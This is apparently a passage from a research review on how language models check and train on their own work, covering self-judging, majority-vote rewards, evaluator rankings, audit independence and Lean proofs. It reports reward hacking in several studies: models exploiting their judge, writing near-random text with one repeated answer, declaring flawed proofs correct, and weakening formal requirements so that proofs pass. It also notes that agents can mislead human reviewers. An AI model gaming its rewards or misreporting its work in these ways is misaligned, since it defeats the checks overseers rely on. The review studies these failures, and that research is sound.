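In a second experiment, the model wrote, solved and judged practice problems in integration, modeled on the qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee. It then scored 43 percent on the exam, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8 percent improvement. They note that this beats GPT-4o's 42 percent, but a one-point lead means little on a twenty-question exam. More interestingly, a model that was better at the exam than GPT-4o rose from 50 to 67 percent with GPT-4o as its judge. One can check an integral by differentiating it, which is much easier than integrating,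 so a judge can be useful on such problems without being able to solve them.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) also found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that self-judging works on Countdown. Reward accuracy dipped after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit the judge, then recovered while true performance kept rising. The prompt mattered here too. An untuned 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

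The best evidence from tasks without such a convenient check comes from *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026). The model writes eight solutions to each question and runs three kinds of check on each solution, five times. One check reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the original, another looks for factual and logical errors, and the last asks whether the answer is correct. The model trains only on solutions that pass every time. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 59.3 to 69.3 percent on one mathematics competition and from 39.3 to 46.0 percent on another, an average gain of 8.4 points. (The abstract gives 16.7, which is the sum of the two gains.) Science improved by 5.6 points on average and programming by 4.2. When the only check was whether the answer was correct, asked equally often, mathematics improved by 4.9 points. Training on unfiltered solutions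 made programming worse, so the filter seems to matter.

Lee and Liang used human-provided answers only to choose among training checkpoints and to test the result. They report up to twelve combinations of sample size and strictness on the same test questions, and the mathematics figures come from the best one, so the 4B figures may be somewhat inflated. But the same settings raised the average in all three subjects for a smaller and a larger model.

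### Verifiers trained with outside help

A model can use outside information to learn to grade its own work, and then grade without that information. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, began with a loop in which Qwen3-8B solves a problem, criticizes its solution and revises it. Without further training, the scores it gave its solutions rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. But a model that can't find the flaw in a solution by itself often can when it also sees a correct solution. Wu and Raghunathan therefore had the model criticize attempts with the reference solution in view, then trained a copy to produce the same criticism without it and rewarded the copy for correct verdicts.

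After twenty rounds of criticism and revision, accuracy on problems the model rarely solves reached 27.4 percent with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with the untrained one. The trained verifier's result is a third higher, so the doubling in the abstract can apply only to the hardest problems, where the final figure was 5.5 percent. The effect was larger on the hardest science questions, where the model scored 1.5 percent without checking, 2.1 percent with an untrained verifier and 21.0 percent with a trained one.

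Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver inside this loop, starting from a model that had stopped gaining from ordinary training on true answers. Its accuracy on first attempts, with no verifier present, rose from 23.7 to 31.2 percent. When the model supplied its own untrained criticism instead, accuracy still reached 29.8 percent, so most of the gain did not require the reference solutions. Both versions still relied on true answers to determine the reward. Bad criticism could therefore waste an attempt but could not get a wrong answer rewarded, which is why self-criticism seems much safer as a hint to the solver than as a score.

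For written proofs there is no final answer to compare, so the Chinese developer DeepSeek started from human grades. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the procedure:

1. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs as sound, slightly flawed or wrong, and the developers trained a verifier to predict these grades.
2. A verifier could predict the right grade while inventing the faults it listed. Mathematicians therefore also graded its analyses, and the developers trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real.
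3. A proof generator then trained on the verifier's scores. About a quarter of its reward depended on an honest assessment of its own proof. Without this incentive, it tended to declare proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors.
4. As the proofs became harder to grade, the system labeled new ones by running many analyses of each and having the second checker confirm the faults. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human grading entirely.

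Running many analyses helps if each has some chance of finding the fault. If that chance is 10 percent and the analyses are independent, all 64 will miss the fault in only about one case in 850. If the verifier cannot detect a type of error, running more analyses will not help. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figures.

Some of the paper's results are scores from the system's own verifier, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and the curves showing that proofs improve with revision, so they can't establish that the verifier is right. The evidence for that comes from the competition results, because mathematicians graded those proofs. The final model wrote, checked and selected its own proofs, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition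 it scored 118 out of 120, against a best human score of 90. The proofs of the problems it solved had passed all 64 of its checks, and on the others it usually identified the real faults. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge its own proofs, given expert grades to learn from.

### Choosing and revising without feedback

Most models have had no such training in checking, and they fail to choose many of the right answers they produce. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain tested two models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. GPT-5.4-mini produced a right answer in at least one of eight attempts on 54.7 percent of the problems, but when it had to pick one of the eight, it picked a right one on only 41.9 percent, choosing a wrong answer on eleven problems it had solved.

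Jain calls this a structural ceiling on self-improvement, but the figures also show that the model chose better than random selection would have. Jain reports that its choices captured 36 percent of the available headroom. If headroom means the distance from the average single attempt to perfect selection, a single attempt was right about 35 percent of the time, and the model's own choice added about 7 points. Jain measures how far selection falls short of perfection, while Song and colleagues measure how much it improves on no selection. Both quantities can grow as models improve, so Jain's finding of a larger shortfall for the stronger model doesn't contradict theirs. A comparison of two models is also weak evidence of a trend.

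Jain also tried judges from other model families. A stronger one raised the result by 3.5 points (three more right choices on 86 problems), and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 (two fewer). The weaker judge's failure is plausible even though GPT-4o succeeded with integrals, because an AIME answer is a bare integer and there is usually no way to check it without redoing much of the problem. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, an earlier comparison of open and commercial models, similarly found that they were not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them.

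Revising work is even harder for a model than checking it, because the model must also find something better. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes an influential result by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Later work in the survey found that models can still make useful corrections when they recheck explicit requirements, and that in literary translation their revisions improve fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original.

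The stagnation experiment this survey uses is weaker evidence than it first appears. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) ran 144 sequences with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and included one external check in half of the sequences. The 55 percent decline in "informational change" is a decline in edit distance, which measures how much the text differs from the previous version. A model that had reached the right answer would also stop changing its text. The rebound after the external check is equally ambiguous, because new material in the prompt usually leads to new wording.

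DeVilling reports, in one sentence and without figures, that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without outside checks. The design allows only 36 such sequences across the three models. The study therefore supports the claim that unaided revision soon turns into rewording, but provides much less evidence about whether the answers could have improved.

### Rewards for consistency and confidence

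Taking a majority vote among a model's answers is also a form of self-checking. If the answers agree more often when they are right, agreement is evidence of correctness that a single answer can't provide. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with its own majority answer and roughly doubled its accuracy on three held-out competitions. On two of the three training sets, the best result matched that from training on true answers.

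On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree. The training itself needs no answer key, but Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping it early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find the peak.

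He et al. found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on agreement or confidence. How each one failed depended on its formula. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer favored short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty favored repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its main answer went from wrong to right or right to wrong on only three. On the rest, the model became more confident in its existing answer.

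A majority-vote reward is informative only while the model's samples disagree, and training on it removes that disagreement. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports this account of the damage. Removing problems with wrong majority answers from the reward kept training stable, whereas leaving them in made the majority answers steadily less accurate before performance collapsed.

The number of training problems also matters, in an unexpected direction. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable over 600 steps, and training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some parameters affect one problem and others push all answers in the same direction, for instance toward a favorite number. With N problems, each problem's own parameters get only 1/N of the training, while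 the shared ones get a push from every problem. A slight common preference can then sway the votes on undecided problems, which strengthens the preference further. If there are few problems, each settles on its own answer before this happens. In Ding's model, collapse begins at about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial chance preference, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident.

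If Ding's account is right, the cancellation of errors that Wilson and colleagues found would be temporary, because a shared direction can emerge. In a small Transformer, removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Nobody has yet tested the theory this way on a large language model.

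Several remedies delay the collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) bases part of the reward on something other than the current model's answers to the original question, for example by using reworded questions. Others add a bonus for rare answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a single problem that a term treating all answers alike leaves their order unchanged. Such a term can keep the right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a wrong majority answer. In their test on mathematics problems, the bonus raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts but lowered accuracy on single attempts.

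A model can improve under such rewards even when the rewards are wrong. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was still wrong, but the model had improved on two other competitions. Ding notes that even random rewards have helped some base models. Part of the benefit must therefore come from something other than learning which answers are correct. Formatting may be part of the explanation. In experiments by Song et al., two models gained more from a first round of training than the filter could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format.

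### When self-checking adds information

A model's verdicts on the answers it currently produces help if it is more likely to accept a correct answer than an incorrect one. This is most likely when checking an answer is a different and easier computation than finding it, as with Countdown expressions and integrals but not trivia. A judge that commits to its own answer before grading also does a separate computation, though not an easier one. The model must also produce some correct answers for the filter to select.

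The condition can hold at the start of a loop and fail later. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, and the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models also became less likely to find a right answer in many attempts at problems they had previously solved only occasionally. In Zhou's experiment, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 31 points to 6 while the pass rate rose, so the loop's own score did not show the decline.

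Testing for this takes only a small number of answers whose correctness is known. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the standard error of the difference for Zhou's initial judge would be about 5 points, small enough to distinguish 31 from 6. The sample has to come from the model's latest outputs, because a judge that could detect the previous round's mistakes may not detect those that training has since favored because the judge missed them.

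## How verification evidence has been ranked

Without a sample of answers known to be right or wrong, there may be little basis for judging an evaluator except whether it is a proof checker, a test suite, a model or a person. Several authors have ranked these kinds of evaluator by the strength of the evidence they give. The authors mostly agree that automatic checks with a definite answer belong near the top and a model's opinion near the bottom, but they disagree widely about where human judgment belongs.

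### Five rankings side by side

Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement divides evaluators into four levels. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, sorts the available checks into eight tiers. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes six levels for anything that checks a language model's reasoning. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) has a five-level ladder for coding agents that work without step-by-step instructions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists seven ways to check an agent's work.

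| Ranking | Levels, strongest first | Ordered by | Place of human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Proof checkers and type systems; tests, compilers and benchmarks; learned judges; the model's own confidence or consistency | Reliability | Outside the four levels, as a last resort |
| Ding and colleagues | I formal verifiers; II executable tests and scores for reasoning steps; III physical experiments or simulators; IV checks against cited sources; V proxy rewards and threats to validity; VI human experts; VII agreement among agents, and logs; VIII the model's own judgment | Soundness and resistance to gaming | Sixth of eight |
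| Yin | L5 a verifier complete for every property (impossible); L4 a proof system for a whole domain; L3 one property in a form a program can decide; L2 known answers, measurements or other objective truth; L1 fixed rules taken from the problem's text; L0 the model's own declaration | Source of the standard, and what a pass guarantees | Outside the levels: people set the standard and audit the evaluator |
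| Macedo | Assertions and exit codes; linters, schemas and other rules; results from the field, such as tests, deployment and customers' responses; a model as judge; human approval | Ability to run unattended | Last, as supervision and not a check |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | Compilation; type checking; unit and integration tests; linting; comparison of metrics; a model as judge; human review | Reliability, by its own description | Last, but labeled "Gold standard" |

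Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how reliable their signals are, and note that the less reliable ones can be used on more tasks. For example, a proof checker works for few tasks, while a model can report its confidence on any task.

Ding and colleagues rank verification evidence by soundness (whether passing the check entails that the claim is true) and resistance to gaming (whether a system can pass without being right), which they say rise together. They put tests above human experts because an agent can mislead a person more easily than it can get a wrong result past an automatic check. This doesn't explain why learned reward models also rank above experts, since Ding and colleagues warn that a learned verifier is a model that a system can game. They also describe the higher tiers as "more nearly automatic", so convenience seems to have become a third criterion.

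Their placements are not always consistent. They put learned verifiers in Tier V in the main text but in Tier II in the appendix. They also conclude in the main text that much of the literature on autonomous research sits in Tiers V to VIII, yet the appendix lists 101 works in Tiers I to III and only 61 in Tiers V to VIII. The appendix sorts research areas by the strongest check each allows, so both can be true if many systems use weaker checks than they could. There is some evidence that they do. Of 26 works that Ding and colleagues coded in detail, 16 used a language model as a reviewer and only 2 reported an outside test such as a laboratory experiment.

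Yin asks who supplied the standard that a verdict rests on, and what a pass guarantees. In one of Yin's examples, a model had to find the values of *a* that give a function a certain maximum. It answered 2, but both 0 and 2 are correct. Substituting 2 into the problem confirms that it works, and this counts as L2 because the check rests on objective truth. No amount of substitution can reveal the missing 0, because the checker tests only the values it receives. A program that computes the full set of solutions and compares it with the answer would reveal the omission. Yin calls this guarantee completeness and assigns it to L3.

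A higher level in this scheme does not mean a more accurate evaluator, and Yin says an L2 check can be right more often than an L3 check. Another model's answer does not count as L2 evidence, because two language models tend to make related errors. The levels are also less distinct than they look. When language models independently applied Yin's written rules, they agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but they agreed less with Yin, with a kappa of only 0.43 to 0.55. Nobody has yet tested the rules with independent human raters.

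Macedo says the coding ladder ranks checks by rigor, but it places a linter, a program that flags suspicious or badly formatted code, above a customer's response to the finished product. A linter usually can't tell whether the software does its job, as a customer can, but it runs in seconds with nobody present, which is what an unattended agent needs. Macedo classified 50 published designs for such agents by their main check: 25 relied on the top level, 10 on rules, 3 on field results, 11 on a model as judge and 1 on human approval. Yet 18 of the 50 required human approval somewhere, mostly before destructive or financial actions. The designers evidently trusted people with the most consequential decisions but seldom used them as the routine check.

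Rankings place people differently mostly because they use different criteria. A ranking by the ability to run without humans must put human approval last. People also do poorly on resistance to gaming, because an agent can mislead them, although it is unclear that they do worse than a learned reward. Yin asks where the standard comes from, and on that question people fall outside the ranking, because somebody has to decide what a test or a formal statement should require. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mixes two criteria in one table, which is ordered by reliability but has human review in the last row, labeled the gold standard.

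Other proposals use people to decide the hardest cases or to measure how accurate the evaluators are. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) suggests automatic checks for routine results, human inspection of random samples, and full human review where the stakes are high. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) proposes that experts check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models change. The experts' verdicts serve as the known answers, so others can use the error rate to judge how far to trust the AI reviewers.

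### Hard cases for a single scale

Suppose a developer wants evidence that a program sorts lists. A proof checker confirms that the program's output is always in ascending order. A programmer then reads the code and notices that it returns an empty list for every input. The proof is valid because an empty list is trivially in order, but the formal statement left out the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input. Ding and colleagues' scale places the proof in Tier I and the programmer's reading in Tier VI. That ranking is right for the claim that the output is in order, but the programmer's reading is much better evidence about whether the program sorts lists.

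The same problem arises when nobody knows whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. If there is a 70 percent chance that it does, a valid proof guarantees the intended claim in only 70 percent of cases, however reliable the proof checker is. The judgment of an expert who assesses the intended claim directly and is right 90 percent of the time may well be better evidence.

Ding and colleagues and Yin both grade each claim separately. A system that proves theorems is in Tier I for the proof, but only in Tier V or VIII for the step that translates an informal conjecture into a formal statement. In Yin's terms, one system can be at L4 for "the theorem is proven" and at L0 for "the answer is correct". This preserves the ranking, but a system no longer has a single grade. Readers also have to notice which claim a check supports. Ding and colleagues say that authors often let their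 best-verified result lend credibility to an interpretation that nobody checked.

Two evaluators can be hard to rank even on the same claim if they differ in coverage. For example, a test suite might check two of a program's ten requirements and catch every violation of those two, while a reviewer checks all ten and catches 60 percent of violations. If a fault is equally likely to affect any requirement, the tests catch 20 percent of faults and the reviewer catches 60 percent. But if a self-improvement loop then trains the system against the reviewer, the system may come to produce the faults that the reviewer misses. The reviewer's rate may fall to 10 percent, while the tests still catch every violation of their two requirements. The ranking therefore depends on whether the loop has used their verdicts to improve the system, and not only on what kind of evaluator each one is.

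Sounder evidence is not always harder to game. An agent that can see its tests may store the expected outputs, but it has little chance of tailoring its work to a panel of experts whose criteria it never learns. The experts may still make more mistakes on honest work than the tests do.

The strength of a check can also depend on its verdict. One reproducible failure refutes the claim that a program always works, while a thousand successes do not prove it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) includes a related asymmetry in its three-level scale. A decisive check is a procedure that settles the exact claim in question, either way. A bounded check is sound but establishes something narrower, and an analytic check is a disciplined reading of the code. Bounded and analytic checks cannot refute a claim. They can support one only with a list of the assumptions that connect the evidence to it, and the claim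 is then labeled "supported" instead of "verified". For the sorting program, this requirement would at least force the developer to write down the assumption that "in ascending order" means "correctly sorted".

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) replaces the single scale with separate hierarchies for internal and external validity, and ranks continuous real-world monitoring highest for external validity. A carefully controlled simulation can therefore score well as evidence of what happened in the simulation but poorly as evidence of what will happen in use.

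### Grading independence on three axes

Repeating a check adds little if the second evaluator makes the same mistakes as the first. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) sets out a six-level ladder for computational results. A result reaches the top level when trusted parties publicly confirm that they have regenerated it with several AI agents. Although these parties are independent, their agents may not be, and the paper concedes that identical bugs introduced by the agents could survive even this check.

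*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats these kinds of independence separately. Its protocol for auditing AI agents grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. The "substrate" is the set of technical components a system's behavior depends on, such as its model, tools and safety filters.

| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor | The system or its operators | A second team in the same organization | A separate organization that the audited party pays | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays |
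| Substrate: what the auditor shares with the system | Same model family and tools | Different model version, some shared tools | Different model family, vendor and tools | No shared learned component, for example a fixed program that anyone can run |
| Evidence: who could have altered it unnoticed | The agent itself | The operator or provider | Only a provider that fabricates records before committing them to a witnessed log | Nobody, short of breaking the secure hardware |

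The overall grade is the lowest of the three axis scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 on the first axis, but if it used the same model as the audited system and relied on that system's own reports, the audit's grade would be 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that compromising one axis is enough to get an undeserved good verdict. An auditor under the developer's control can approve anything, one that shares the system's model will tend to miss what the system missed, and altered records can support any conclusion.

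A person who redoes an important check scores 3 on the substrate axis for that check, since people share no model or software with the system. This puts human judgment at the top on that one criterion, but a person can still make some of the same errors as the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

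They also work through an example in which a company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. They assume that 90 percent of such an agent's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system. The second agent then catches only 9.9 percent of the faults the first one missed. If the team reports 60 percent of the faults it finds, the audit discloses 5.9 percent of those missed faults (0.6 × 0.099). It finds none of the faults that only tamper-evident logs would reveal. Because the 90 and 60 percent figures are assumed, the example shows how shared errors can undermine an audit but not how often they do.

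Taking the lowest grade is safer than averaging. Across all 64 combinations of grades in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the average overstated the protection against a worst-case fault in 92 percent of cases and the minimum in 27 percent. But audits with the same minimum can differ greatly. An internal team with a fully independent substrate and the best evidence has grades of 1, 3 and 3, while a regulator-appointed auditor with only ordinary logs has 3, 3 and 1. Both audits get an overall 1, though the model gives the first a 51.6 percent chance of exposing a worst-case fault and the second no chance. An audit graded 2, 2 and 2 has a 45.8 percent chance, lower than the internal team's despite its higher minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require auditors to publish all three grades.

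Taking the minimum also treats a 2 on one axis as comparable to a 2 on another. Splitting one level on a single axis into two could change overall grades even if the audits stayed the same.

The rule can be too harsh when applied to research. Zhou's audit of self-play would get a 0 because Zhou ran both the experiment and the audit, even though the audit compared answers with a public answer key and anyone with the open models can repeat it. *AgentStripes* (2026), which grades evidence about AI agents, has a level for evidence that comes from the developer but that anyone can rerun, so its integrity depends on the rerun and not on the developer's word. It also records who carried out a check separately from how strong the check was. Keeping the two separate seems better for published experiments, while Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule makes more sense when outsiders can't repeat the work.

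None of the three axes measures coverage. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that applied their grades to its own records of 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 of them because the reading might have been incomplete, and 74 of those readings had stopped at exactly the software's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Such a record can be signed, witnessed and impossible to forge, but still cover only the beginning of a document. The protocol therefore requires each important record to include a statement of what it covers, and keeps that statement outside the grade.

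### Whether stronger evaluators bring stronger improvement

Chen and colleagues report that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator ranks highest. Their examples are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. FunSearch improved known bounds for the cap set problem in mathematics, and AlphaEvolve found faster matrix-multiplication code that Google uses in its AI infrastructure. Systems that write whole research papers rely more on judgments of novelty and importance, and their results have been less dependable. Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern in the literature rather than a measured law.

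The pattern may have other causes, because strong checkers cluster in programming and mathematics. As Chen and colleagues note, experiments in those fields are quick to run and easy to publish, so they attract more work. Gains are also easier to demonstrate there. A system that gets better at programming can pass more tests, but one that improves just as much at choosing research questions may have no accepted way to show it. A survey of demonstrated improvement will therefore favor fields with strong checkers even if the checkers don't cause the improvement. Chen and colleagues also mention an exception, a method that improved code generation by training a model on its own samples without a verifier.

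A more informative comparison keeps the task fixed and changes the evaluator, as Tan and colleagues did with competition mathematics. Training on true answers raised accuracy most, majority votes raised it less, and the model's own verdicts lowered it. The advantage of true answers fits Chen and colleagues' ranking, but the other two results do not, at least on a literal reading, because the ranking places agreement among a model's answers below language-model judges. A model judging its own answers is an especially weak language-model judge, which is one reason the type of evidence is a poor guide to its reliability.

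Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe an evaluator by its error rates instead. Let ρ₀ be its false-positive rate and ρ₁ the share of right answers it rejects. With rewards of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, right answers earn 1 − ρ₁ on average and wrong ones ρ₀. The difference, 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, is the same quantity as the discrimination score in Zhou's experiment. If both rates are known, one can correct an observed reward r:

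corrected reward = (r − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

On average, this is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In experiments by Cai, Wang and colleagues, correcting for the two rates improved training with both artificial and real verifier errors. A loop can therefore learn a good deal from a poor evaluator if its error rates have been measured and stay the same. In Zhou's self-play, the false-positive rate rose sharply, so a correction estimated at the start would soon have been very inaccurate.

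The kind of error a verifier makes may matter as much as how many it makes. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for tasks that lack one. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the generated verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct solutions, while the benchmark's official verifiers more often accept wrong ones. Since Tan and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones, a generated verifier might be the safer training signal even where it is less accurate overall. Nobody has tested this yet, and *Veritas* leaves to future work whether verifiers that agree better with official verdicts also lead to better rounds of self-improvement.

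"Stronger improvement" can also mean either finding acceptable solutions more efficiently or becoming able to get new kinds of task accepted. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates the two. In 36,864 paired runs of an agent that repairs small logical programs, showing the agent counterexamples reduced the number of verifier calls but did not change which tasks it could complete. Changing the agent's permissions made a new task possible. Lu also shows that repeating a randomized check and taking the majority verdict makes the verdict more reliable without widening the set of tasks the verifier can accept. A better evaluator may therefore speed up a loop considerably without extending the range of tasks it can complete.

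The controlled experiments support the claim that, on a given task, a loop learns more from a signal that more accurately distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. This claim is narrower than the survey's. The experiments don't show that moving up one level in a ranking brings a predictable gain, or that differences between evaluators explain why some fields have advanced faster than others.

### When the goal itself is wrong

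All of these rankings compare evidence that a system has met some standard, but they don't measure whether the standard was worth meeting. A loop could make a program faster and confirm every gain with flawless measurements, even though the program's users needed it to be easier to maintain. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point about audits, writing that a high grade on a badly designed one yields "only well-attested irrelevance".

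Chen and colleagues call this failure frame lock-in and argue that it is harder to detect than the other ways a loop can fail. A collapse in the variety of a model's outputs shows up in quantities that the loop already tracks, but every internal measure may keep improving when the goal is stale. Chen and colleagues describe physics simulations in which agents found the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. Whether those agents succeeded depends on whether the goal was to find the answer or to understand the physics.

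A faulty measure of a good goal is an easier problem. In A-Evolve-Training, an experiment covered by the survey, an AI system ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks without human involvement. It detected that its development score was reaching record highs while performance on an external measure stayed flat, and began to treat a high development score as a warning. It could do this because it had the external measure to compare against. People had decided beforehand that the external measure was a good objective.

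Yin accepts that a check cannot show that its own standard is right, but regards the choice of standard as another claim that one can grade in the same way. This works once somebody has proposed a goal. Users can report whether faster software helped them, and experts can assess whether a research plan is sound. SoundnessBench, a benchmark for assessing research plans, has 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labeled with reviewers' scores. The twelve leading models tested on it were too optimistic about the proposals.

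Chen and colleagues object that judging a proposed goal is only half of the task, because someone also has to think of alternatives and notice when a question that still scores well is no longer worth pursuing. In Yin's example of a missing solution, a checker that receives only the value 2 cannot discover that 0 was also correct. Similarly, an evaluator that receives only the current goal cannot discover a better one. Software can compute the full set of solutions to an equation, but no comparable procedure lists all the goals that a research program might have.

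Researchers may still be able to measure how well a system copes with a bad goal. Chen and colleagues suggest giving systems objectives that are deliberately outdated or misspecified, and scoring them on whether they notice. One could record how much evidence a system needs before it abandons the objective, or whether it drops a line of work whose score is still rising and later turns out to be right. They wrote in July 2026 that such a benchmark would be feasible to build but did not yet exist. Its designers would have to know which objectives were bad, so it could only test whether a system recognizes mistakes that people already understand.

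## What a formal proof does and does not establish

The rankings that include proof checkers put them at or near the top. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Lean, which Anthropic and OpenAI both use for their mathematical results, is a programming language that includes such a checker. When Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem is true as stated. Lean does not check whether the statement matches what its author meant, so if a model writes the statement, that match is self-graded.

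### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Other programming languages have types for numbers and text in much the same way. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a proof applies this function, Lean only has to confirm that the types match. Longer proofs consist of many such steps, and a small program called the kernel checks all of them against a short list of rules.

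Much larger programs, including language models, may search for the proof, but the kernel checks only the finished proof, so mistakes made during the search don't affect the verdict. An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, or assume something extra by adding an axiom. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones, so a reader can find either problem quickly.

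This evaluator has a false-positive rate of zero. If EM is the share of attempts that are valid proofs, the judge-truth gap becomes −EM × (1 − TPR), which is never positive. Trying more candidates doesn't change this. The highest of a thousand noisy scores is probably inflated by luck, but a proof that the kernel accepts on the thousandth attempt is as good as one it accepts on the first. The main technical risk is that a long search might find a bug in the kernel, so Lean users check important proofs with several separately written kernels.

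Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes an 11-day search under these conditions, in which dozens of agents running a Claude model proved 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them. Humans guided the mathematics only with occasional high-level instructions, such as which result to prove soon. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, yet about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof come from those attempts. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the kernel checked those lines too. The agents were searching for a proof, not training a model, but a training loop that rewarded accepted proofs would have the same protection.

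The agents also wrote their own definitions and intermediate theorems, but the result does not depend on whether these matched what the agents intended. A misstated intermediate theorem may be useless, but if the final proof uses it, that step is still valid. Only the final statement, which involves just whole numbers, addition and powers, had to be stated correctly, and a comparison program confirmed that it matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's community library.

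### A sorting function that loses its input

For software, even a simple statement can be hard to get right. In the earlier sorting example, "the output is in ascending order" was too weak a requirement, and so are the obvious repairs. Each row of this table adds a requirement to those above it.

| Requirement added | A wrong function that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list |
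| It has the same length as the input | Return a list of zeros of that length |
| It contains the same values as the input | List each value once, then repeat the largest to fill the space, so that 1, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 2 |
| It contains each value as many times as the input does | None |

With all four requirements, each list of numbers has exactly one permissible output, so a proof that a function meets them establishes that it sorts correctly. The proof does not establish how fast the function runs. A function that tries every possible order until it finds an ascending one could also be proved correct, but it could take longer than the age of the universe to sort 30 numbers.

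A model that writes both a function and its requirements can make its task easier by weakening the requirements, which it cannot do if a person writes them. A loop that keeps whatever the checker accepts will then tend to favor weak requirements, because it is easier to prove that a function meets them.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. Swapping the order of the two clauses gives "for every point, some point has a value at least as high", which can be proved at once because each point can serve as its own answer. Another faulty version omits the requirement that the set be non-empty. It is false, so it cannot be proved, and the failed attempts may reveal the mistake.

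### How often the formal statement is wrong

The same paper reports a pilot study in which 19 percent of a leading system's formal statements from graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues studied the problem in more detail by having an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 theorems from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations as well-formed, but two model judges agreed that the meaning was right in only 57.7 percent of the 227. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and a majority confirmed 54 as wrong. At least 27 percent of the well-formed translations therefore differed in meaning from the textbook theorems.

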